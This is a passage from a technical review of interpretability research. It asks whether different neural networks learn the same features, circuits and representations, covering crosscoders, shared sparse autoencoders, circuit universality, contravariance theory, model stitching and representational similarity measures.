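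Changing the penalty does not remove every bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used BatchTopK in the first crosscoder comparison of models with different architectures. They point out that training rewards features that help reconstruct both models, so it tends to miss features exclusive to one. Their alternative reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In a synthetic test where the true features were known, this recovered more of the exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Amplifying either feature changed the model's answers in the expected direction.

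These findings about how the models behave are useful, but the method cannot measure the size of the difference between them. The researcher decides in advance how many entries to reserve, and training will fill those entries however much the models differ.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the idea of a common dictionary to several vision models at once. One model's activations determine the active features, and each model's decoder uses those features to reconstruct that model's activations. SharedSAE, from September 2026, does something similar for four language models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Half of the time during training, the system scales the four models' feature values so that no model dominates, adds them up, and picks the 128 features with the highest totals. The rest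 of the time, it uses the values of one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works with a single model.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Feature values correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as when Ognev and colleagues matched separate dictionaries afterwards. With 128 features selected separately per model for each token, about 59 were common to all four models. Researchers can add a new model without changing the existing features by training only a new encoder and decoder. For models added this way, the shared dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as a dictionary of their own would have.

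This comes closer to the periodic table than anything else so far, since every model is on the same list, but it is weaker evidence that the models learned the same features. Training rewards each model's feature values for reconstructing the other models' activations, so the training itself produces some of the agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this for two of their three tests of sharing. The third test, whether a feature's description still fits in other models, is not part of the training objective, and many descriptions did fit. However, only about 11% of the descriptions were clear enough to pass their strict filter, similar to the rate for the separate dictionaries.

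### One model, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether retraining an autoencoder produces the same features. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose could compare feature directions directly because both autoencoders in a pair described the same layer. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

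Separate training runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M with dictionaries of about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,000. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders of the older L1 type overlapped more than TopK autoencoders. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so any single run misses features that a person would find meaningful.

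Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) that the amount of training data also matters. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features that had a consistent partner in the reference, and the share that also met the 0.7 threshold.

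| Training tokens | BatchTopK, consistent partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, consistent partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations about as well as the reference did, but only 17% of the BatchTopK features were strict matches. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that a dictionary contains the features another run would find.

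In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test was looser, because it compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same feature in another run.

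Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, although Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

The unstable features also occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, even though their directions changed. To see how this can happen, suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets describe every point in the space perfectly. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no features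 match at a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They placed 100 known features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in real models. About 8% of the GPT-2 features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of training.

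Comparing subspaces can help show whether two dictionaries capture the same information, but it gives up much of the appeal of features. A shared subspace has no name like "chemical bonds", and measures such as CCA can already compare subspaces. Restricting the comparison to stable features would keep the names, but a feature used only for an unusual skill, such as reading chess notation, could look unimportant because it would hardly affect predictions on ordinary text.

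### What a 60% match shows

Suppose a researcher has dictionaries of 10,000 features each for models A and B, and 60% of A's features have a match in B. She then trains a second dictionary on model A and finds that only 65% of its features match the first. Many of the 4,000 features without a match in B may therefore reflect differences between dictionary training runs rather than differences between the models.

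| | A and B | A and A again |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match | 6,000 | 6,500 |
| Features without a match | 4,000 | 3,500 |

The difference between the models accounts for only about 500 of the 4,000 unmatched features, since 3,500 go unmatched even between two dictionaries trained on the same model. If the second of those dictionaries had matched 95% of the first, the difference between the models would have accounted for about 3,500.

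The rate for one model compared with itself serves as a ceiling, just as the null baseline serves as a floor. If 5% of features would match by chance, then A and B get

(60 − 5) / (65 − 5) = 0.92

of the way from chance to the ceiling. This does not prove that A and B are nearly the same. The 3,500 features that fail to match even within model A could hide real differences, and the matching gives no way to find them.

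The ceiling also has to be measured with the same matching procedure as the comparison between models. The published figures of 30%, 42% and 75% come from comparing directions by cosine similarity, which is meaningless between two models whose units do not correspond. A researcher who matches A with B by correlating feature values has to match A with itself the same way.

### Why a feature count does not measure capability

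A model with more features cannot necessarily do more, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary does not always contain more information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of shapes that come in three colors and three forms. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each color and form. A larger dictionary for the same model could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because this lets it describe any shape with one active feature instead of two.

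Leask and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2, where a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". SharedSAE had two features for the word "United".

Like CKA, counting matched features does not show which model is better, even when every model has a dictionary of the same size. The total number of features is equal by design, and one-to-one matching gives both models the same number of matched features. If 6,000 of model A's 10,000 features have partners in model B, then 6,000 of B's have partners in A, and each model has 4,000 left over.

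A feature may also seem to be missing from a model because the autoencoder failed to find it. When Leask and colleagues added features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones, some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were missing information that the model had. An autoencoder can fail in the same way on features that are rare in its training text. Ordinary web pages contain few formal proofs, for example, so an autoencoder trained on them may have no feature for a proof technique that the model uses well.

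The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability because a feature is present. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which cannot do anything useful. Many of the features still received descriptions that accurately predicted when they would be active. Checking whether features recur across runs revealed the problem, because the share of stable features fell sharply. But even a stable feature shows only that a pattern is reliably present in the activations, and the rest of the network may not use that pattern.

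Two models can use the same feature in different ways. Ognev and colleagues scored how SharedSAE's features related to each model's inputs and how they affected its outputs. Across pairs of models, the correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. A feature for arithmetic errors might help one model correct its own sums but only help another recognize marked homework. Telling these cases apart requires changing the feature and seeing how the model's answers change.

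## Matching circuits and algorithms across models

Researchers trace circuits to find out what a network does with its features. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. If different networks solved a task with the same circuit, a researcher could learn to recognize it in one network and then look for it in others.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described an early example of a procedure that a person can read from a network's weights. In InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, some neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. They get most of their input from earlier neurons that respond to simpler curves and lines. The connecting weights are positive for earlier neurons that respond to a similar angle and negative for those that respond to the opposite angle, and the positive weights trace out a curve.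 The later neuron therefore responds when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (Olah et al., 2020) reported curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but called this only anecdotal evidence for universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form across models. Proving it would require finding the same features, and not just correlated neurons, at several layers of many networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each network.

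*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality, in which all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow the same principles but each model implements them with somewhat arbitrary components. If the strong form holds, a researcher can look for a known circuit in a new model by searching for each of its parts. If only the weak form holds, she has to recognize any member of a family of circuits, including ones nobody has seen before.

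### Finding a circuit and comparing it with another

The best-known circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later contains another "Dr", the model tends to predict "Okafor". In transformers, this behavior depends mainly on two attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Okafor" carries a mark for "Dr". At the second "Dr", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the token with that mark and makes the model more likely to predict it.

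A researcher who did not know about these heads could find them as follows:

1. Write a prompt with a known answer, such as "Dr Okafor arrived late. The nurse greeted Dr".
2. Write a corrupted version with a different answer by changing the first name to "Lindqvist".
3. Choose a measure of success, such as the model's score for "Okafor" minus its score for "Lindqvist". Suppose this is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one.
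4. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with those from the corrupted run. If the measure falls from 4 to −1, the component matters a lot. If it falls to 3.9, it hardly matters. Repeat for every component.
5. Keep the components that matter most, and overwrite everything else with activations from the corrupted run. If the model still predicts "Okafor", the circuit is faithful to the model's behavior.

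Step 4 is slow in a large model, so researchers usually use gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* and kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They warn that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

Researchers usually compare two circuits within one model using the Jaccard index, the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of 20 components share 12, the index is 12/28, or 0.43. The index does not work across models, because a head in one model, like a unit, has no fixed counterpart in another. Researchers instead compare the roles that heads play. For example, they score every head on how strongly it behaves like an induction head,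 and check whether each model's circuit contains a head with a high score. They can then ask whether the roles together implement the same algorithm, even if one model uses three heads for a role and another uses one.

### Group operations

In small networks, researchers can try to work out the whole computation. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single operation in the set. The turns of a 12-hour dial form a group, in which turning by 5 hours and then by 9 has the same effect as turning by 2. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards form another.

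They found that the networks did the following:

1. Convert each of the two inputs into a matrix.
2. Multiply the matrices.
3. For each possible answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest for the correct answer, because what remains is the matrix that changes nothing.

On the dial, 5 and 9 become rotations by 150° and 270°. Their product is a rotation by 420°, or equivalently 60°. Rotating back by 30°*c* for a candidate answer *c* leaves a rotation by 60° − 30°*c*, and the diagonal entries of that rotation's matrix add up to 2 cos(60° − 30°*c*). This sum is 2 for the correct answer of 2 o'clock, 1.73 for 1 or 3 o'clock, and −2 for 8 o'clock.

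Most groups allow several kinds of matrix. For rearrangements of the five cards, one kind is a single number, +1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, and another is a 4 × 4 matrix. In one network, removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the activations raised the loss (a measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

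Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four runs each, and all the networks fitted this description. But across 50 runs on the five cards, with the same data and design, the networks differed in which kinds of matrix they used and how many. Transformers consistently used fewer kinds than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took the results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

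Even the weak form is in doubt for this task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different procedure, which relies on cosets. These are blocks of group elements, such as all the rearrangements that move the first card to third place. If specialists can disagree about the algorithm inside a tiny network, identifying one in a model with billions of parameters will be much harder.

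### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a dial, has produced a similar dispute. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm and report that other networks with the same accuracy use a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

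The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and doubles its angle. For 5 and 9, the midpoint lies at 210°, halfway from the center to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the center. For example, 1 + 1 also equals 2, but its midpoint lies at 30°, which also doubles to 60°.

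| | 5 + 9 | 3 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two numbers | 150° and 270° | 90° and 270° |
| Clock: sum of the angles | 420° = 60°, or 2 o'clock | 360° = 0°, or 12 o'clock |
| Pizza: position of the midpoint | 210°, length 0.5 | Center of the circle, length 0 |
| Pizza: doubled angle | 420° = 60°, or 2 o'clock | None |

The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the center of the circle, which has no angle. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have this midpoint, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12, so the pizza algorithm cannot tell them apart. The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer *c* show the same weakness:

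clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between neighboring numbers. For 5 + 9, the correct answer gets a clock score of 1 and a pizza score of 0.5. For 3 + 9, every candidate answer gets a pizza score of 0.

Networks compensate by using several circles at once. Zhong and colleagues trained theirs to add on a dial with 59 numbers. On the simplest circle, neighboring numbers are about 6° apart, so two numbers that differ by 29 are 177° apart, or almost opposite each other. On a circle with steps twice as large, the same two numbers are only 6° apart. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

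The networks can be told apart because the score the pizza algorithm gives the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, while the clock algorithm's score does not. On a scale where 0 means this difference fully determines the correct answer's score, the pizza network was at 0.17 and the clock network at 0.85.

Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the strength of attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher strength. All the networks in this comparison had 100% accuracy on sums they had not trained on, so testing them on such sums could not have told them apart. Among other networks, only 34%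 of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles.

### One algorithm after all?

Later work suggests that the clock and pizza networks have more in common than this. McCracken and colleagues argue that both implement a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. The sum 5 + 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only hour on the dial that does the same. In the networks, each neuron responds to a block of neighboring numbers on one circle, and the correct answer is where the blocks from several circles overlap. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial. The number of circles they counted in clock, pizza and simpler networks fits this prediction.

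In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the first layer after attention looks almost identical in the clock and pizza networks. In both, two directions account for over 99% of the variance, and the activations form a disc, as expected under the pizza algorithm. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. However, a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations, needed four directions, and its activations formed a torus (the surface of a ring).

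These results make universality more plausible than it seemed in 2023, although part of the agreement comes from describing the algorithm more abstractly. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. The abstract description is enough to explain why all these networks can add, but predicting which sums a network will get wrong requires details such as how much its scores depend on the difference between the inputs.

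### Evidence from language models

Tigges and colleagues followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one task, the model gets a text in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. In another, it has to complete a date range with a year later than the first.

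Most of the models developed induction heads after about 2 billion tokens of training, regardless of size, and could complete the date ranges soon afterwards. The heads in a circuit often changed later in training, as some stopped performing their function and others took it over. But the algorithm stayed the same, and it was similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components. This is good evidence for weak universality, at least among models with the same design and training data.

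Matching circuits is less useful for comparing capabilities. All but the smallest model ended up about equally good at each task, so shared circuits could not have ranked them. The same kind of component can also have opposite effects in different models. Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of repeated words, make GPT-2 worse at naming Mary because they suppress the correct name, but they help Pythia by suppressing the wrong one.

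Models with other designs can have the same ability without the same components. Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads, can also complete repeated sequences. *Towards Universality* (2024) found that Mamba's mechanism is similar to the induction circuit in transformers, with slight differences. Someone searching Mamba for induction heads would find none and might wrongly conclude that it can't complete repeated sequences.

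*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether circuits are consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (different tasks use different parts). The study covered five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% by importance score in at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

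| | Circuits of attention heads and feedforward blocks | Circuits of single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap (Jaccard index) between two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Removing the addition circuit, for example, typically harmed a model's science answers about as much as removing the science circuit did. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tried in one model, behaved much like those made of neurons.

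The bottom row is also a problem for comparisons between models. The first two rows come from one common method of estimating importance. With large components, this method's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between two methods' circuits for the same task. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Shared components may be ones that every task needs, although researchers have often taken them as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. In one encouraging exception, removing the parts that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks.

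*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two code-writing models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, Wilam wrote prompts that used the concept in many ways and kept the neurons that were active in all of them. For a *for* loop, Wilam then removed the neurons that were also active when the word "for" appeared in a comment or a variable name. The share that remained shows how much of the circuit is specific to the concept.

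The models broadly agreed on which concepts had the most specific circuits, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. These circuits were clearest about two thirds of the way through Qwen (layers 17 to 19 of 28) but about one fifth of the way through DeepSeek (layers 6 and 7 of 32), so matching layers by relative depth would have missed the correspondence. Qwen had a tight cluster of neurons for Rust's system of types and traits, which Wilam did not detect in DeepSeek. The study did not relate the circuits to programming skill, so this difference does not show that Qwen writes better Rust. Wilam checked the effect of removing neurons only for Python in Qwen, where four concepts passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.

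### Must good solutions be alike?

Experiments can show that particular networks share a circuit, but only a theory could show that all successful networks must share one. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from an idea that Huh and colleagues also used, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. "Contravariance" refers to this inverse relation.

They distinguish two kinds of agreement. In weak alignment, a linear map (plus a constant shift) converts one network's activations at a layer into the other's. In strong alignment, individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. Their first theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighboring layers, then at the earlier layer

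share of units that match ≥ *m* / *d*

where *d* is the layer's width and *m* is the smallest number of units that any network of that design must use there to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, then at least 60% of the units match.

The proof uses the fact that a typical unit outputs zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. This creates a bend in the next layer's activations at the point where the unit switches on, and no linear map can remove it. So if the next layers of the two networks are weakly aligned, their bends must be in the same places, which means the units that cause them match.

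A second result, which they call zippering, starts at the end of the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, their earlier layers must be strongly aligned, one after another, back toward the input. This requires several conditions:

- Both networks must be minimal, with no redundant units in any layer. A machine that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only two internal states. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives an example with four states that produces the same outputs, so equal behavior does not imply equal structure when one machine is wasteful.
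- The weights must not belong to a set of exceptional cases. A random choice of weights has no chance of landing in this set, but training does not choose weights at random.
- The final layers must agree exactly, or very closely in a version of the theorem that allows for errors.

The version that allows for errors gives this bound:

share of units that match ≥ 1 − *e*² × (product of *L*² over the layers between) / ((1 − *θ*)² × *d*)

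Here *e* is the mismatch at the final layer, *θ* is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and *L* limits how much the mismatch can grow with each layer back. With *d* = 1,000, *θ* = 0.9, *e* = 0.1 and *L* = 2, at least 94% of the units match three layers back. Ten layers back, the bound is far below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated *L* for real networks, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee holds in practice.

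In transformers, the theory predicts matching attention heads and feedforward units, but it does not predict matching coordinates in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

Yamins and Nayebi suspect that real networks use a moderate or high share of their units, since larger models keep improving. If so, and if the other conditions hold, many neurons should match between networks trained on the same data. But only 1% to 4% of neurons had close counterparts in Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 copies. Even allowing for their strict threshold, the gap is large enough to suggest that at least one condition fails. Cifuentes's results also depend on conditions, since machines with similar behavior must have similar minimal structures in certain restricted classes, but not in general.

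### Could a circuit certify an untested capability?

The standard method for finding a circuit explains an ability that researchers have already observed in a model. It requires prompts, correct answers and a measure of the model's success, so it cannot show that a model has an ability without testing the model on the task.

A researcher could instead look for components that she knows from another model. If an untested Pythia model has induction heads and successor heads (which predict the next item in a sequence), she could reasonably guess that it can complete the date ranges, because in other Pythia models those heads appeared at about the same time as the ability. This guess depends on the other models' test results. It would be much weaker for a model with a different design, and weaker still if the evidence were a set of large components that also serves unrelated tasks. Even within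 Pythia, successor heads do not reliably indicate skill, because they weakened later in training while performance on the date ranges did not.

Circuits are more useful when a researcher understands the whole algorithm, because she can then predict performance on inputs that a benchmark leaves out. For example, a network that uses a single pizza circle on the 12-hour dial can only guess on the 12 pairs of opposite numbers, out of 144 pairs. A benchmark of ten random sums would include none of those pairs about 41% of the time, and the network could then get a perfect score. Someone who knew the circuit would know which sums to check. So far, researchers have this level of understanding only for very small networks and narrow tasks.

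Failing to find a circuit is even weaker evidence. The network may solve the task in another way, as Mamba completes repeated sequences without attention heads. The search method may also have missed the circuit, since two standard methods often disagree. Or the circuit may be too spread out to detect. In Wilam's study, some concepts had fewer than about 20 specific neurons, and removing those neurons had no measurable effect. Yet probes for these concepts were over 97% accurate, so the network did encode the information.

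Contravariance theory could make a missing circuit more informative. If every minimal solution to a hard task had to contain certain units, then a minimal network without them could not solve the task. This argument requires showing that the network is minimal and that the task is hard enough, and Yamins and Nayebi leave both to future work.

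## Testing whether similar representations do the same work

Similarity scores, shared features and shared circuits are evidence about capability only if networks that look alike inside also behave alike. Very small networks can look alike inside but behave differently, and they can also behave identically but look different inside.

The three networks in this example use the four inputs and the features *a* = (1, 1, −1, −1) and *b* = (1, −1, 1, −1) from the CKA example. Network 1 has both features in its hidden layer and outputs *a* + *b*. Network 2 stores *b* at three times the size and gives it an output weight of 1/3, so its output, *a* + (1/3)(3*b*), matches network 1's on every input. The CKA between their hidden layers is 0.78. Network 3 has the same *a* and *b* as network 1, plus a unit that stores *c* = (1, −1, −1, 1) at three times the size and has an output weight of 0. Its output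 also matches network 1's, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.16.

Two networks can have the same hidden layer, containing *a* and *b*, while one outputs *a* and the other outputs *b*. The CKA between their hidden layers is 1, but they give different answers on inputs 2 and 3. If the correct answers are *a*, the first network scores 100% and the second 50%.

### How much freedom a hidden layer has

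Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived how far this freedom goes in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes

output = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

where *x* is the input and *W*₁*x* is the hidden representation. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ has no effect on the output, because *Q*⁻¹ cancels *Q*. Tripling *b* is one such change. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, like *c*, as long as the output weights ignore it or cancel it out.

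Braun and colleagues described every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. For most of these solutions, the training data do not determine the table of similarities between inputs, which can look like almost anything. In a task about items in a hierarchy, the hidden activations of one perfect solution form the shape of an elephant. The data determine the table only for two economical kinds of solution, those with the smallest weights overall and those with the smallest hidden activations and output weights. These two kinds generally have different tables, so economical networks that compute the same function can still have representations that don't fully match.

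They then looked for a reason why trained networks so often resemble each other. Good performance on new data does not require an economical solution, and neither does resistance to noise in the inputs. Resistance to noise in the weights does. Suitably scaled random noise in the weights raises the expected error in proportion to

(size of the hidden activations)² + (size of the output weights)²

If *b* and its output weight both have size 1, they contribute 1 + 1 = 2. Tripling *b* and dividing its output weight by 3 raises this to 9 + 1/9 ≈ 9.1. Every other rescaling also gives a total above 2, so noise in the weights favors one scale, and with it one similarity table. Two networks may therefore look alike because training favored small weights in both, and not only because they do the same thing.

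The theory covers only linear networks, but Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They deliberately altered its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. Ordinary training from small starting weights instead produced a similarity table that reflected the digits, so the experiment shows that such misleading representations are possible, not that they are typical.

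### Stitching, transferred probes and ablation

Several tests go beyond comparing activations and check what a network can do with them. One is model stitching:

1. Take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B.
2. Join them with a small connector, such as a single linear map.
3. Train only the connector on the task, leaving A and B unchanged.
4. Divide the accuracy of the joined network by B's own accuracy.

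Suppose the task is to tell the four inputs apart. Network C has both *a* and *b* and gets 100%. Network A has only *a*, so it has to guess between two inputs and gets 50%. When A's early layers feed C's late layers, the connector cannot supply the missing *b*, and accuracy falls from C's 100% to 50%, a ratio of 0.5. When C's early layers feed A's late layers, the connector discards *b* and accuracy stays at A's 50%, a ratio of 1. This shows that C holds more of the information the task requires, which CKA cannot show because it is symmetric.

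Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if the connector is unlimited and B's late layers are the best possible, stitching works perfectly if and only if A's layer contains all the information about the correct answers that B's layer does. They compared layers of 58 image models in 12,459 pairings, and the two directions often gave different results, so they use the lower of the two ratios as the score.

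The score depends on how powerful the connector is. A powerful enough connector could start from the raw pixels and reach a ratio of 1, because it could do the same computation as B's early layers. A very weak connector fails even when both networks have the same information in different forms. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that there is no universal setting and that researchers have to choose a connector that suits their purpose.

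Stitching scores also depend on the difficulty of the task. For the same networks, scores were almost always higher on a task with 20 broad categories than on one with 100 narrow categories, so an easy task can make two networks look equivalent when they are not. The experiments used only image models and joined only networks of the same general type, so it is unknown how well these results carry over to language models.

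Stitching also measures the information a layer makes available, rather than how its own network uses it. In the earlier example of the two networks that answer with *a* and *b*, a connector can move *a* to where the second network's late layers read *b*. The joined network then gets every answer right, although the second network alone gets half of them wrong.

A transferred probe tests whether two networks encode a property in a similar way. The researcher trains the probe on one network's activations and applies it to the other's, usually after mapping one set of coordinates onto the other. A successful transfer also doesn't show that either network uses the property, because a probe can read *b* perfectly from the network that answers with *a*.

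Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component by removing it. Removing *b* from that network changes none of its answers, while removing *a* ruins them. But a component the network uses can seem unimportant if the network has a backup. With two copies of *a*, each with half the output weight, removing either copy leaves the sign of every answer unchanged. A large effect can also be misleading, since removing a whole component may disrupt computations unrelated to the one under study. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* uses ablation to evaluate similarity measures, because a measure that covers all the information in a layer may poorly reflect the information that later layers use.

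### Grading similarity measures by behavior

Researchers have also tested which similarity measures best reflect differences in behavior. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) collected many versions of a representation and used the most accurate as a reference. For each measure, they checked whether versions further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy.

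They first deleted the weakest directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and used a probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two networks with different random starting weights. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected it with about 85% deleted and accuracy at 70%, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

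The table gives the rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy for BERT models.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and starting weights | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Randomness in later training | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
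| Randomness in all training | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Randomness in all training | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The measures do well when the representations differ in obvious ways, such as coming from different layers. They do badly in the last two rows, which compare complete models that had the same design and training data but differed on unusual inputs. A replacement for benchmarks would have to handle comparisons more like these.

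*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 image models on 20 datasets. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and measured how similar the resulting predictions and mistakes were across models. Procrustes similarity had the highest average correlation with this behavioral similarity (0.70), followed by CKA (0.66), RSA (0.53), linear regression (0.30) and CCA (0.22). The behavioral measures also agreed with each other much more (average correlation 0.85) than the representational similarity measures did (0.58). However, the 19 models included untrained ones, and Procrustes similarity was particularly good at separating these from trained models. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested coarse distinctions. The correlations would probably be lower among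 trained models of similar quality.

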